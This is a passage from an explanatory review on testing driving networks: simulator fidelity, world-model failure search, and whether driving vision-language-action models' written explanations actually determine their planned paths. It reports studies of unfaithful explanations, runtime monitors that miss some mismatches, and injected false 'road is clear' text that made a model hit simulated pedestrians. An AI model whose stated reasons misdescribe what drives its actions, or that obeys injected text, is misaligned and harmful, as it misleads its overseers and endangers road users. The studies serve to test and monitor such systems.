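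Zhao and colleagues also give examples of faulty images from two other simulators. In DriveArena, the lane markings in the front view differ in colour, length and position from those in the rear view, and a junction can change shape from one moment to the next. HUGSIM blurs the area around moving vehicles, and networks often mistake the blur for an obstacle. A network could brake for the blur while a tree that uses exact distances would keep driving. These examples come from the developers of a rival platform, so they may not be typical.

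A synthetic road image should look realistic and also lead the network to rely on the same parts of the scene as a photograph would. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, propose a test of the second requirement called Decisive Feature Fidelity. They used 2,126 pairs of images, each a photograph taken from a moving car and a synthetic copy of the same view. For each image, a program searches for the smallest area it must replace to change the network's output. Averaging several searches gives a map of the decisive areas on a 16 × 16 grid. The score is the mean squared difference between the two maps in a pair, so 0 means the network used the same evidence in both images.

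The researchers applied the test to three networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. The rank correlation between output agreement and evidence distance was −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for the drivable area and 0.13 for lane lines. It would be close to −1 if matching outputs guaranteed matching evidence. In one steering example, the outputs for the photograph and its copy were almost identical (a squared error of 0.0006), but the evidence distance was 0.361, compared with less than 0.087 for 95% of pairs in the set used to fix the thresholds.

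A large distance would worry an engineer who planned to test a tree in that simulator. Suppose the steering network relies on the lane markings in photographs but on the edge of the grass in synthetic images. On a simulated road with worn markings, the network would steer as well as before, and a tree that uses the distance from the lane centre would agree with it. On a real road with worn markings, the network might let the car wander while the tree still predicted steady steering.

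The random search for decisive areas adds noise to the score, and the experiments use single images, not drives. The score also requires a real photograph of the same scene, which the engineer doesn't have for a road that exists only in the simulator. Safaei and colleagues say that for deliberately modified scenes, the method is better suited to checking whether the evidence stays stable under controlled changes than to matching one real image. The engineer could run the full test on the dry road, where photographs are available, but would then have to assume that the simulator reproduces the wet road equally well.

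### Roads predicted by a neural network

A *world model* is a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next state from the present state and an action. Repeating the prediction produces a whole drive without a conventional simulator. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a world model to find situations in which a trained controller fails. They tested the method on a car that parks itself, a simulated humanoid robot that has to stay upright, and DonkeyCar, a simulated car that follows a winding track by camera.

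The method takes its data from the log of the controller's own training, which contains the setting of each run and every observation, action and reward. To score a new setting c, such as an unseen track, it works like this:

1. Compute a starting state from c.
2. Predict the controller's next action from the current state.
3. Predict the next state from the current state, the action and c.
4. Predict the probability that the run ends here, and the probability ŷ that it has failed if so.
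5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the run has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.
6. Do this for several random versions of the run, and average the results.

Each version adds the sum over time of P(run ends at t) × ŷ_t to a track's score, so a track scores high if its predicted runs tend to end in failure. Scoring a setting takes about a millisecond, while one real simulation can take tens of seconds.

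In step 2, the world model contains a copy of the trained controller instead of the controller itself. The researchers fitted this copy to the recorded actions. They measured how closely it follows the controller and how far the predicted states are from the real ones after 30 steps. The state errors are in standardised units, with two simple predictions for comparison.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
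|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the copied actions | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| State error of the world model | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| State error if nothing changed after the start | 1.29 | 1.96 | 1.03 |
| State error of the average training run | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The copy is least accurate for DonkeyCar, the task closest to the engineer's. Its R² there is 0.64, so it fails to explain 36% of the variation in the controller's actions. The world model clearly predicts better than assuming that nothing changes, but for the humanoid and DonkeyCar its error is less than 10% lower than the error from repeating the average training run. The world model also sometimes predicts that the car keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed.

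Xu and colleagues argue that this is good enough because they only use the scores to decide which settings to try first. Each method proposed 50 settings, and the researchers ran them all in the original simulator with the real controller. With the best search method for each task, an average of 14.5 proposals for parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for DonkeyCar produced new failures. Random testing found fewer than one new failure in parking and DonkeyCar, so the world model saves a lot of work. But about three quarters of its DonkeyCar proposals did not produce a new failure, and the researchers needed the original simulator to find out which.

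The predictions also got worse on unfamiliar roads. A standard measure of ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen failing setting scores higher than a randomly chosen passing one, and guessing would give 0.5. For DonkeyCar, this probability fell from 0.83 on tracks like those in the log to 0.75 on tracks with the most total curvature. For parking, it fell from 0.82 to 0.63 when the target slot was not in the log.

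The world model was much worse at ranking failing tracks when the researchers stopped its prediction after the first step instead of running it to the end. Stopping halfway still lowered its score on their main measure by a quarter. A controller's first response to a new road is therefore a poor guide to where it will end up, and testing with a single edited image has the same problem.

Testing the half-page tree in this kind of world model would compare the tree with another imitation of the network. Both imitations might leave out the same behavior, such as slowing for chevron boards, and would then match each other but be wrong about the network. Connecting the real network to the world model would remove that problem, and Xu and colleagues list it as future work. The network would then act on predicted observations, so errors in the predicted road would still affect its actions.

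### When the test road is itself an approximation

The engineer wants to use a simulated wet road to check the decision tree that approximates the network. The simulation also needs checking, and the obvious way to do that is to compare it with the real wet road the engineer was trying to avoid.

Errors in the simulated road can hide a real disagreement or produce a false one. In the earlier gust example, the network's steering had a limit that the one-line surrogate program lacked, and b measured how strongly steering moved the car. The network recovered from any push below 5b, while the program recovered from every push as long as b was above 0.2. Suppose the real wet road has b = 0.4, so the network recovers from pushes below 2, but the engineer doesn't know this and tests in a simulator with a slightly different b.

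| | Network recovers from pushes below | Push to 1.8 | Push to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with too little grip (b = 0.3) | 1.5 | Network fails, program recovers | Network fails, program recovers |
| Real wet road (b = 0.4) | 2.0 | Both recover | Network fails, program recovers |
| Simulator with too much grip (b = 0.5) | 2.5 | Both recover | Both recover |

A simulator with too much grip does not show the disagreement after a push to 2.2, and one with too little shows a false disagreement after a push to 1.8. Running a thousand drives in either simulator would make the result more precise but would not correct the error.

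Checking a simulator can be much safer than testing the network, which makes the regress less of a problem. To find b, a human driver can steer a car gently on a wet test track and measure how far it moves sideways. Nobody has to let the network slide off a bend, and the same measurement can be used in many tests of many trees. It will still leave some uncertainty. If the engineer knows only that b is between 0.3 and 0.5, the test should cover the whole range. Across that range, both controllers recover from any push below 1.5, and only the program recovers from a push above 2.5. For pushes between 1.5 and 2.5, the simulation can't show whether both recover.

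The engineer can also repeat the paired rollouts in a second simulator. If the two cars diverge at the same bend in both simulators, a rendering fault is a less likely explanation than if they diverge in only one. If each simulator were wrong about 10% of drives and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 1%. Real simulators' errors are not independent. For example, two simulators that both use a bicycle model without sliding will agree about a wet bend and both be wrong. Disagreement between simulators is often more informative than agreement, because it shows which conditions the engineer should check on a real surface.

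Before changing the simulated road, the engineer should compare it with the real one. The network can drive the real dry road safely, so recordings of its drives are available. If its path in the dry simulator differs from those recordings, the simulator has an error that needs fixing before any claim is made about the wet road. Recordings of people driving on real wet roads can be used to check the rendered images. If the network chooses a different action for a rendered image than for a recorded one from the same position and in the same weather, the rendering is affecting the result.

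Some of the paired drives should then take place on a closed track, with sprinklers for the water and soft barriers where the simulator predicts that the car will run wide. Running only the drives in which the simulator predicts a disagreement, much as Xu and colleagues ran only the proposed failures, can show that a predicted disagreement doesn't occur on the track, but it can't reveal disagreements that the simulator fails to predict. The engineer therefore also needs some drives in which the simulator predicts that the two cars will stay together.

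Limited track time restricts how much such spot checks can prove. If 20 independent track drives all end as the simulator predicted, the simulator could still be wrong, at 95% confidence, about up to 14% of the population of drives that the engineer sampled. Track tests also cover only speeds at which someone is willing to let the network fail.

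## Written explanations given by driving models

Some driving networks generate their own explanations, so nobody has to fit a decision tree to them. A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs a sentence such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking", together with a path for the next few seconds. People who treat the sentence as an explanation assume that the path depends on it, so a different sentence would have led to a different path. They also assume that the stated cause is the real one, so the VLA would have kept its speed if the car ahead had not braked.

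A written explanation can affect a model's path even if it misdescribes the scene, and an accurate explanation may have no effect on the path. For example, a model that mistakes a parked car for a braking one might generate "slow down" and then plan a slower path because of those words. Another model might compute its path directly from the images, and its text might name the right cause only because it comes from the same images.

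### From camera images to a sentence and a path

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, a study from the Korean university KAIST, write the process as two steps:

c ~ p(c | x)

a ~ p(a | c, x)

The inputs x are the camera images, the car's recent motion and text such as a navigation instruction. The model generates text c by sampling from a distribution that depends on x, then samples a path a from a distribution that depends on both c and x. Because the path depends directly on x, the model could compute it without using c.

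The study covers four driving VLAs, which pass the text to the path in different ways.

| Model | Form of the text | How the text can affect the path |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | A structured chain of reasoning | The model continues the same sequence, adding movements from a fixed vocabulary after the text |
| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 (NVIDIA) | One sentence with a decision and its cause | A separate module gradually turns random noise into a path, using internal representations of the text and images |
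| ORION | Questions and answers about the scene | A planner works from a summary vector, not from the text itself |

In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. They warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

### Turning a sentence into a prediction

The engineer has to turn a written explanation into a prediction before testing it, a step the half-page tree doesn't need. For example, Alpamayo-1.5 generated the sentence "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane," which leads to three predictions, each with its own test.

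| Prediction | Test |
|---|---|
| The path moves left within the lane | Compare the path with the lane centre |
| With "nudge right" in the text and the same images, the path moves right | Edit the text |
| Without the bin, the path stays in the middle of the lane | Edit the images |

Each test requires the tester to settle details that the sentence leaves open. "Nudge" has no stated size, and "left" could mean left of the lane centre or left of the car's heading. "Keep distance" refers to the gap to another car, which the planned path doesn't contain. Even "stop" can be ambiguous. In *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), an automatic judge decided that a path contradicted the word because the nearly stationary car was moving at a few centimetres per second. A tester should therefore fix the thresholds before seeing the path, just as the engineer writes down the tree's implications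 before a paired rollout.

The model generates new text when the road is modified, which gives the engineer another choice. The engineer could check whether a pattern in the dry-road sentences, such as "it slows for bends", still holds in the wet, or whether each new sentence fits the new path generated with it. A model that generates "keep speed, the road is clear" before a wet bend and then keeps its speed passes the second check but fails the first. Most of the studies below run versions of the second check.

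### Editing the model's own text

To find out whether the path follows from the text, Manalu and colleagues changed the text and kept everything else fixed. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a collection of annotated city driving, and 349 driving events from PhysicalAI-AV, a set of NVIDIA recordings. In each scene, the model first generated its own text and path. The researchers then replaced the text, had the model generate a new path from the same images with the same random seed, and measured the average distance between matching points on the two paths. They made five kinds of edit:

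- *Mistake*: a language model rewrites the decision, so that "nudge left" because of a truck on the right becomes "nudge right" because of a truck on the left.
- *Negate*: a fixed template reverses the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes carrying on along a clear road.
- *Swap*: a decision sentence from another scene replaces the model's own.
- *Delete*: the model gets no text at all.
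- *Filler*: the model gets a string of dots and line breaks as long as the original text.

A model's path may shift a little whenever any word changes, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

extra effect = d(edit) − d(paraphrase),

where d is the average distance between the new path and the original. To compare models, they divided this by the distance that the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the resulting percentages, calculated from the distances they report.

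| Model and recordings | Mistake | Negate | Swap | Delete | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 16.6% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

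For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text matters more than changing its meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision has no more effect than a paraphrase. For Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the text hardly changes the path, but all three edits to the decision shift it, and the largest effect of any change in meaning is 19.46% of the camera effect. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text is only weakly coupled to the driving.

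The percentages are hard to interpret because blanking the cameras doesn't show how far the path would move if it followed the edited text exactly. That distance depends on the edit. If the text changes from a half-metre nudge to the left to a half-metre nudge to the right, a path that follows it exactly ends one metre from the original. The distance is much larger if the text changes from "stop" to "carry on" for a car travelling at 10 metres per second. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop the car after about 17 metres, while carrying on would take it 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds that the Alpamayo models plan, so the two paths end 47 metres apart. The mistake edits moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, but the path could have followed the text completely for nudges and hardly at all for stopping.

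The distances also have no direction, so they don't show whether a path moved the way the new text called for. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, examined direction in the CARLA simulator. Of the texts the researchers wrote for ORION, only the one that told it to accelerate made it brake harder than usual. They also took a text that ORION had generated before braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the planned distance over three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and a text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text affects ORION's path, but its meaning doesn't explain how.

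### Removing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues tested whether each model's text names the real cause by removing the object it named from the images. They marked the object in every frame and camera view where it was visible, then erased it with an image-editing model that also removes shadows and reflections. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The models then generated new text and a new path from the edited images.

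The new text never treated the removed object as still present. That is a good sign, but a program that only captions images would also pass this test. The more important test of the explanation is whether the path changed as the original sentence implied. Manalu and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand and found that the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre described in the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same. They do not report how often this happened.

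A stricter test would also remove objects of similar size that the text doesn't mention. If erasing an unmentioned parked van moved the path as far as erasing the truck the text names, this change would not be evidence that the truck was the cause. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *CausalDriveBench* by labelling objects as active causes, dormant causes or distractors. They asked driving VLAs questions about causes and compared each with the general-purpose model that shares its language component. The driving VLAs scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower, so training a model to drive can make it worse at identifying causes.

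### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked the simplest prediction, that the path goes in the direction the text gives. They took the scenes in which a model's unedited text called for a move to the left or right and recorded which side the path ended on.

| Model | Recordings | Path ended on the side given in the text | Gap between the typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
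|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's text and path more likely agree because both come from the same inputs than because the path follows from the text, since editing the decision had little effect on the path. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, and a gap of seven metres suggests that many of its scenes were turns at junctions. An instruction to turn left would produce both "left" in the text and a path to the left.

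For the Alpamayo models, agreement is no better than chance. But the study doesn't measure the path's endpoint relative to the lane, so a bend in the road could put the endpoint on the wrong side. Yu and colleagues show this with the trash-bin sentence. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which seems to contradict "nudge left". But the lane bent to the right, and the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane centre to 0.54 metres left of it. A count based on endpoints would score this correct sentence as a contradiction.

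Even a slight bend can cancel a one-metre nudge. A car that travels a distance s along a bend of radius R ends up about s²/2R to one side of its initial heading, so a bend with a radius of 2 kilometres moves the endpoint by about a metre over 64 metres. A car that starts one degree out of line with a straight lane is displaced by about the same amount over the same distance.

Curvature could explain the whole mismatch only if it affected nearly every scene. If every path followed its text, but in a share k of the scenes the road's shape outweighed the manoeuvre and made the endpoint's side random, the expected agreement would be (1 − k) + k/2. Even allowing for sampling error, k would have to be above 90% to get close to the observed 46%. That is possible if most of the manoeuvres were small nudges, but less plausible if many were lane changes.

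The median endpoints of the two groups are also only one centimetre apart. If the paths had moved a metre in the direction stated in the text, the medians should be about two metres apart. Bends scatter the endpoints of both groups, but they shouldn't bring the medians together unless they tend to run against the stated direction. With about 78 scenes in each group and a standard deviation of 5 metres from bends, chance alone would shift the gap by about a metre. A one-metre nudge would therefore probably have shown up, but a half-metre nudge might not have. Nudges around an obstacle would leave no gap if the car returned to the lane centre within 6.4 seconds.

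Curvature may therefore account for a good part of the Alpamayo result, but we can't tell from these figures how much. Yu and colleagues judged Alpamayo-1.5 by hand, taking the road into account, and found that the path contradicted the text in 26 of 100 cases. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues left out sentences that were wrong about the scene and included many about speed or staying in lane.

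The text edits avoid the problem because the original and edited texts lead to two paths in the same scene, so subtracting one path from the other cancels the effect of the bend. If "nudge left" becomes "nudge right", the new path should lie to the right of the old one on any road. Manalu and colleagues already have these pairs of paths, so they could test this by reporting the signed sideways difference.

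### Text that fits the path without causing it

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a study led from Stanford University, separate two properties of generated reasoning. It is *functional* if it improves the driving, and *faithful* if it reflects the process that selects the action. Their driving model generates text in three stages, a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a short decision z₃ such as "keep lane, yield". In the strict sense of faithful, the observation o can affect the path a only through this chain:

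o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in a driving model's written explanation, the path must turn right, and the model must have no way to recover the original path from the images.

This condition is much stronger than "faithful" in the sense used so far, because the text could still correctly explain a path that the model computed directly from the images. It is also hard for any real driver to meet. "Keep lane" doesn't describe the shape of the next bend, so a model that worked out its path from those two words alone couldn't stay in the lane.

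Testing the strict condition requires interventions on the text, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical during training. They use consistency instead, and check five pairs:

- the scene and its description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

They prove that a strictly faithful model passes all five checks, assuming a perfect judge. An unfaithful model can also pass, because it can compute its path in a way its text doesn't describe and still generate text that fits. If the network that slows for chevron boards generated "sharp bend ahead, slow down", all five pairs would be consistent on the training roads, but the explanation would be wrong because the network is responding to the boards.

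To judge consistency automatically, the researchers trained Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that labels each pair consistent or inconsistent. Its training labels came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. On 250 held-out labels, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 0.87 overall. It was least accurate at judging whether the description supports the justification (0.78) and most accurate at judging whether the justification supports the decision (0.94).

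They then trained a driving model on data from the United States, with a reward that combined Pinocchio's scores with closeness to a human driver's path. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of its responses passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for its path and 27.7% before either kind of training. Its path error was about 4% larger than that of the path-only model. On unseen American scenes, 64.8% of responses passed, so the text was only slightly less consistent in the new country. Gemini both judged these results and supplied the critic's training labels, so errors in its judgments of consistency could raise the score without improving the text.

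The study's most direct test on modified roads uses 66 German scenes edited with Gemini to include a hazard, such as a fire on the road, a falling cyclist or a vehicle driving the wrong way. A response counted as fully correct only if the text identified the hazard, the path was a suitable reaction to it, and the text gave the hazard as the reason for that reaction.

| Model | Suitable text | Suitable path | Right in both |
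|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained on path error only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues report that the text and the path were both suitable in 7.6% of responses from the model trained with Pinocchio, against 4.6% for the comparison model, and describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement. The percentages match 5 responses out of 66 and 3 out of 65, so the difference is two responses and could easily be chance. The model trained with Pinocchio produced a suitable path in about 21 scenes, but the text was also suitable in only about five of them. If suitable text and suitable paths had occurred independently, they would have coincided in about four scenes, so the text was a poor guide in these scenes to whether the car would react to the hazard.

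### Why the text and the path can change together

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, proposed the *reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis*, which holds that the reasoning a driving model learns to generate is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. They trained models with different parts of the input or reasoning missing. Planning scores fell sharply without information about the car's own motion and the route, but changed little without the reasoning text. The models' attention weights also showed that planning relied mainly on the motion and route information.

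Manalu and colleagues point out that this compares different models. A model trained without text may learn to plan without it, so it doesn't show how another model uses its text. Their edits instead test a single trained model. The results support the hypothesis fairly well for ORION but much less for Alpamayo-1.5, whose path responds to the meaning of its text.

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), by two NVIDIA researchers, seems to point the other way. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, then again with each of eight disturbances to the images, including fog, darkness, glare and sensor noise. The text changed by at least one word in 5,443 of the 15,968 disturbed runs. The path shifted by 21.8 metres on average when the text changed and by 4.1 metres when it didn't, a ratio of 5.3. Each distance is the square root of the sum of squared shifts at all 64 points on a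 path, so dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives a typical shift per point of about 2.7 metres with changed text and 0.5 metres without.

This pattern could appear even if the text had no influence on the path. Suppose fog hides the car ahead in a third of the scenes. In those scenes, the model represents the road as empty, so the text changes from "keep distance" to "keep lane" and the path speeds up. In the other scenes, neither changes much. The path would then shift far more in scenes where the text changed, even if the model never used the text to compute the path. Editing only the text would leave that model's path unchanged. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link is correlational and that the text and the path may share earlier computations.

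The direct edits to Alpamayo-R1 fit this account. Swapping or negating its decision moved the path by only 2% to 3% of the camera effect, although rewriting the decision moved it by 15% of that effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that text edits affected Alpamayo-1.5 three to five times as much as Alpamayo-R1. They attribute the difference to the newer model's extra reinforcement learning, but they also report that it has a stronger language component and more training data, so any of these could be responsible.

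Random sampling may add to the correlation. The Alpamayo models draw both their text and their path at random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run, but if a longer or shorter text uses more or fewer random numbers, the path will start from different noise. The average distance from the human driver's path was 2.00 metres on clean images and rose by only 0.01 to 0.30 metres on disturbed ones, as one would expect if many of the paths on disturbed images were other reasonable choices. Running the model twice on the same clean images with different seeds would show how much of the shift comes from sampling, just as running a network twice measures simulator noise in a paired rollout.

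The text can still be a useful warning even if it doesn't cause the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat any change in the text as an alarm for a large shift in the path. With mild noise, the alarm caught 78.7% of the large shifts and went off in 4.1% of the other cases. With severe noise, it caught 63.3% and went off in 27.1%, so it was least reliable on the most heavily changed images. The alarm also needs a clean copy of the same images for comparison, which a car driving through real fog doesn't have.

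### Checking the text while the car drives

Yu and colleagues compare the text with the path from the same moment, a method that needs no clean copy. They call a program that makes this comparison a *monitor*. To test several monitors, they collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo-1.5 as it drove in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real recordings.

The researchers first checked the sentences by hand, because a path that matches a false sentence isn't reassuring. Of the 150 sentences, 50 were unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't in the scene. Another 26 were reliable but didn't match the planned path, which left 74 that were both reliable and consistent with it.

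The simplest monitor looks up the text's phrases in a dictionary, turns the path into labels such as "slow down", and checks whether the labels match the text. Another gives the text and the path's coordinates to a language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. The *lane-aware* monitor also gives the language model the car's distance from the lane centre at each point, taken from a detailed map. The table shows how the monitors did on the 100 reliable sentences.

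| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | none | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Path coordinates | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | not measured |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

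Adding the lane information cut the false alarms with every judge, mainly because the monitor no longer classified an ordinary bend as a sideways manoeuvre. Speed is a greater obstacle. The model plans a new path every 0.1 seconds, and among the language-model judges only Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing out an answer, came close to that speed, but it raised a false alarm on 30% of the matching pairs. A monitor could check fewer plans, since successive plans overlap, or wait for two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm. With Qwen as the judge, waiting for two raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

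Mismatched paths were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than matching ones (2 of 74), and the lane-aware monitor caught all 7 unsafe mismatches with every judge. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, 5 matched their text, and a monitor that looks only for mismatches cannot be expected to catch those. One annotator labelled most of the main set alone, so the error rates depend partly on that person's judgement.

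These monitors test whether the text describes the planned path, which is useful to a passenger or safety driver. They don't test whether the path depends on the text or on the cause given in the text. A perfect monitor would never flag a model that always computed its path first and then generated a matching sentence.

### Single plans and whole drives

Manalu and colleagues, Foutter and colleagues, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested open loop, so no car followed the planned paths. Yu and colleagues collected their pairs from closed-loop drives but ran the monitors on the recordings afterwards, so the alarms did not affect how the car drove. None of these results shows whether a written explanation holds over a whole drive on a modified road.

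Nguyen and colleagues did let the edited text affect the driving. On an empty city street in CARLA, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's text at every step with a claim that a car was in the way. At a single step, this shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres on average. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the false text, the car was 20.1 metres behind its normal position. An effect that looks small in one plan can therefore build up over a drive.

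They also placed real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Without the text, the model stopped every time. With it, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a larger obstacle, a car that blocked the lane.

CARLA's images are unfamiliar to the Alpamayo models, which NVIDIA trained on real recordings, so a test in CARLA is already a test on a changed road. Nguyen and colleagues think the unfamiliar images weakened the visual part of the model and so strengthened the effect of the text, and they treat the measured effects as upper bounds. On another empty route, the model stopped permanently in all four trials while its text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. With text telling it to accelerate, it finished the route every time.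 If the text has more influence when the images are unfamiliar, a test on ordinary roads would underestimate how much a false sentence could change the driving on unfamiliar ones.

These studies simulated clear weather, and none of them changed the grip of the road. On the engineer's wet bend, a driving VLA might generate "slow down for the bend" and plan a path that slows down, which would satisfy every monitor. If that path brakes as late as it would on a dry road, the car may still slide off, and neither the sentence nor the planned path would show it.
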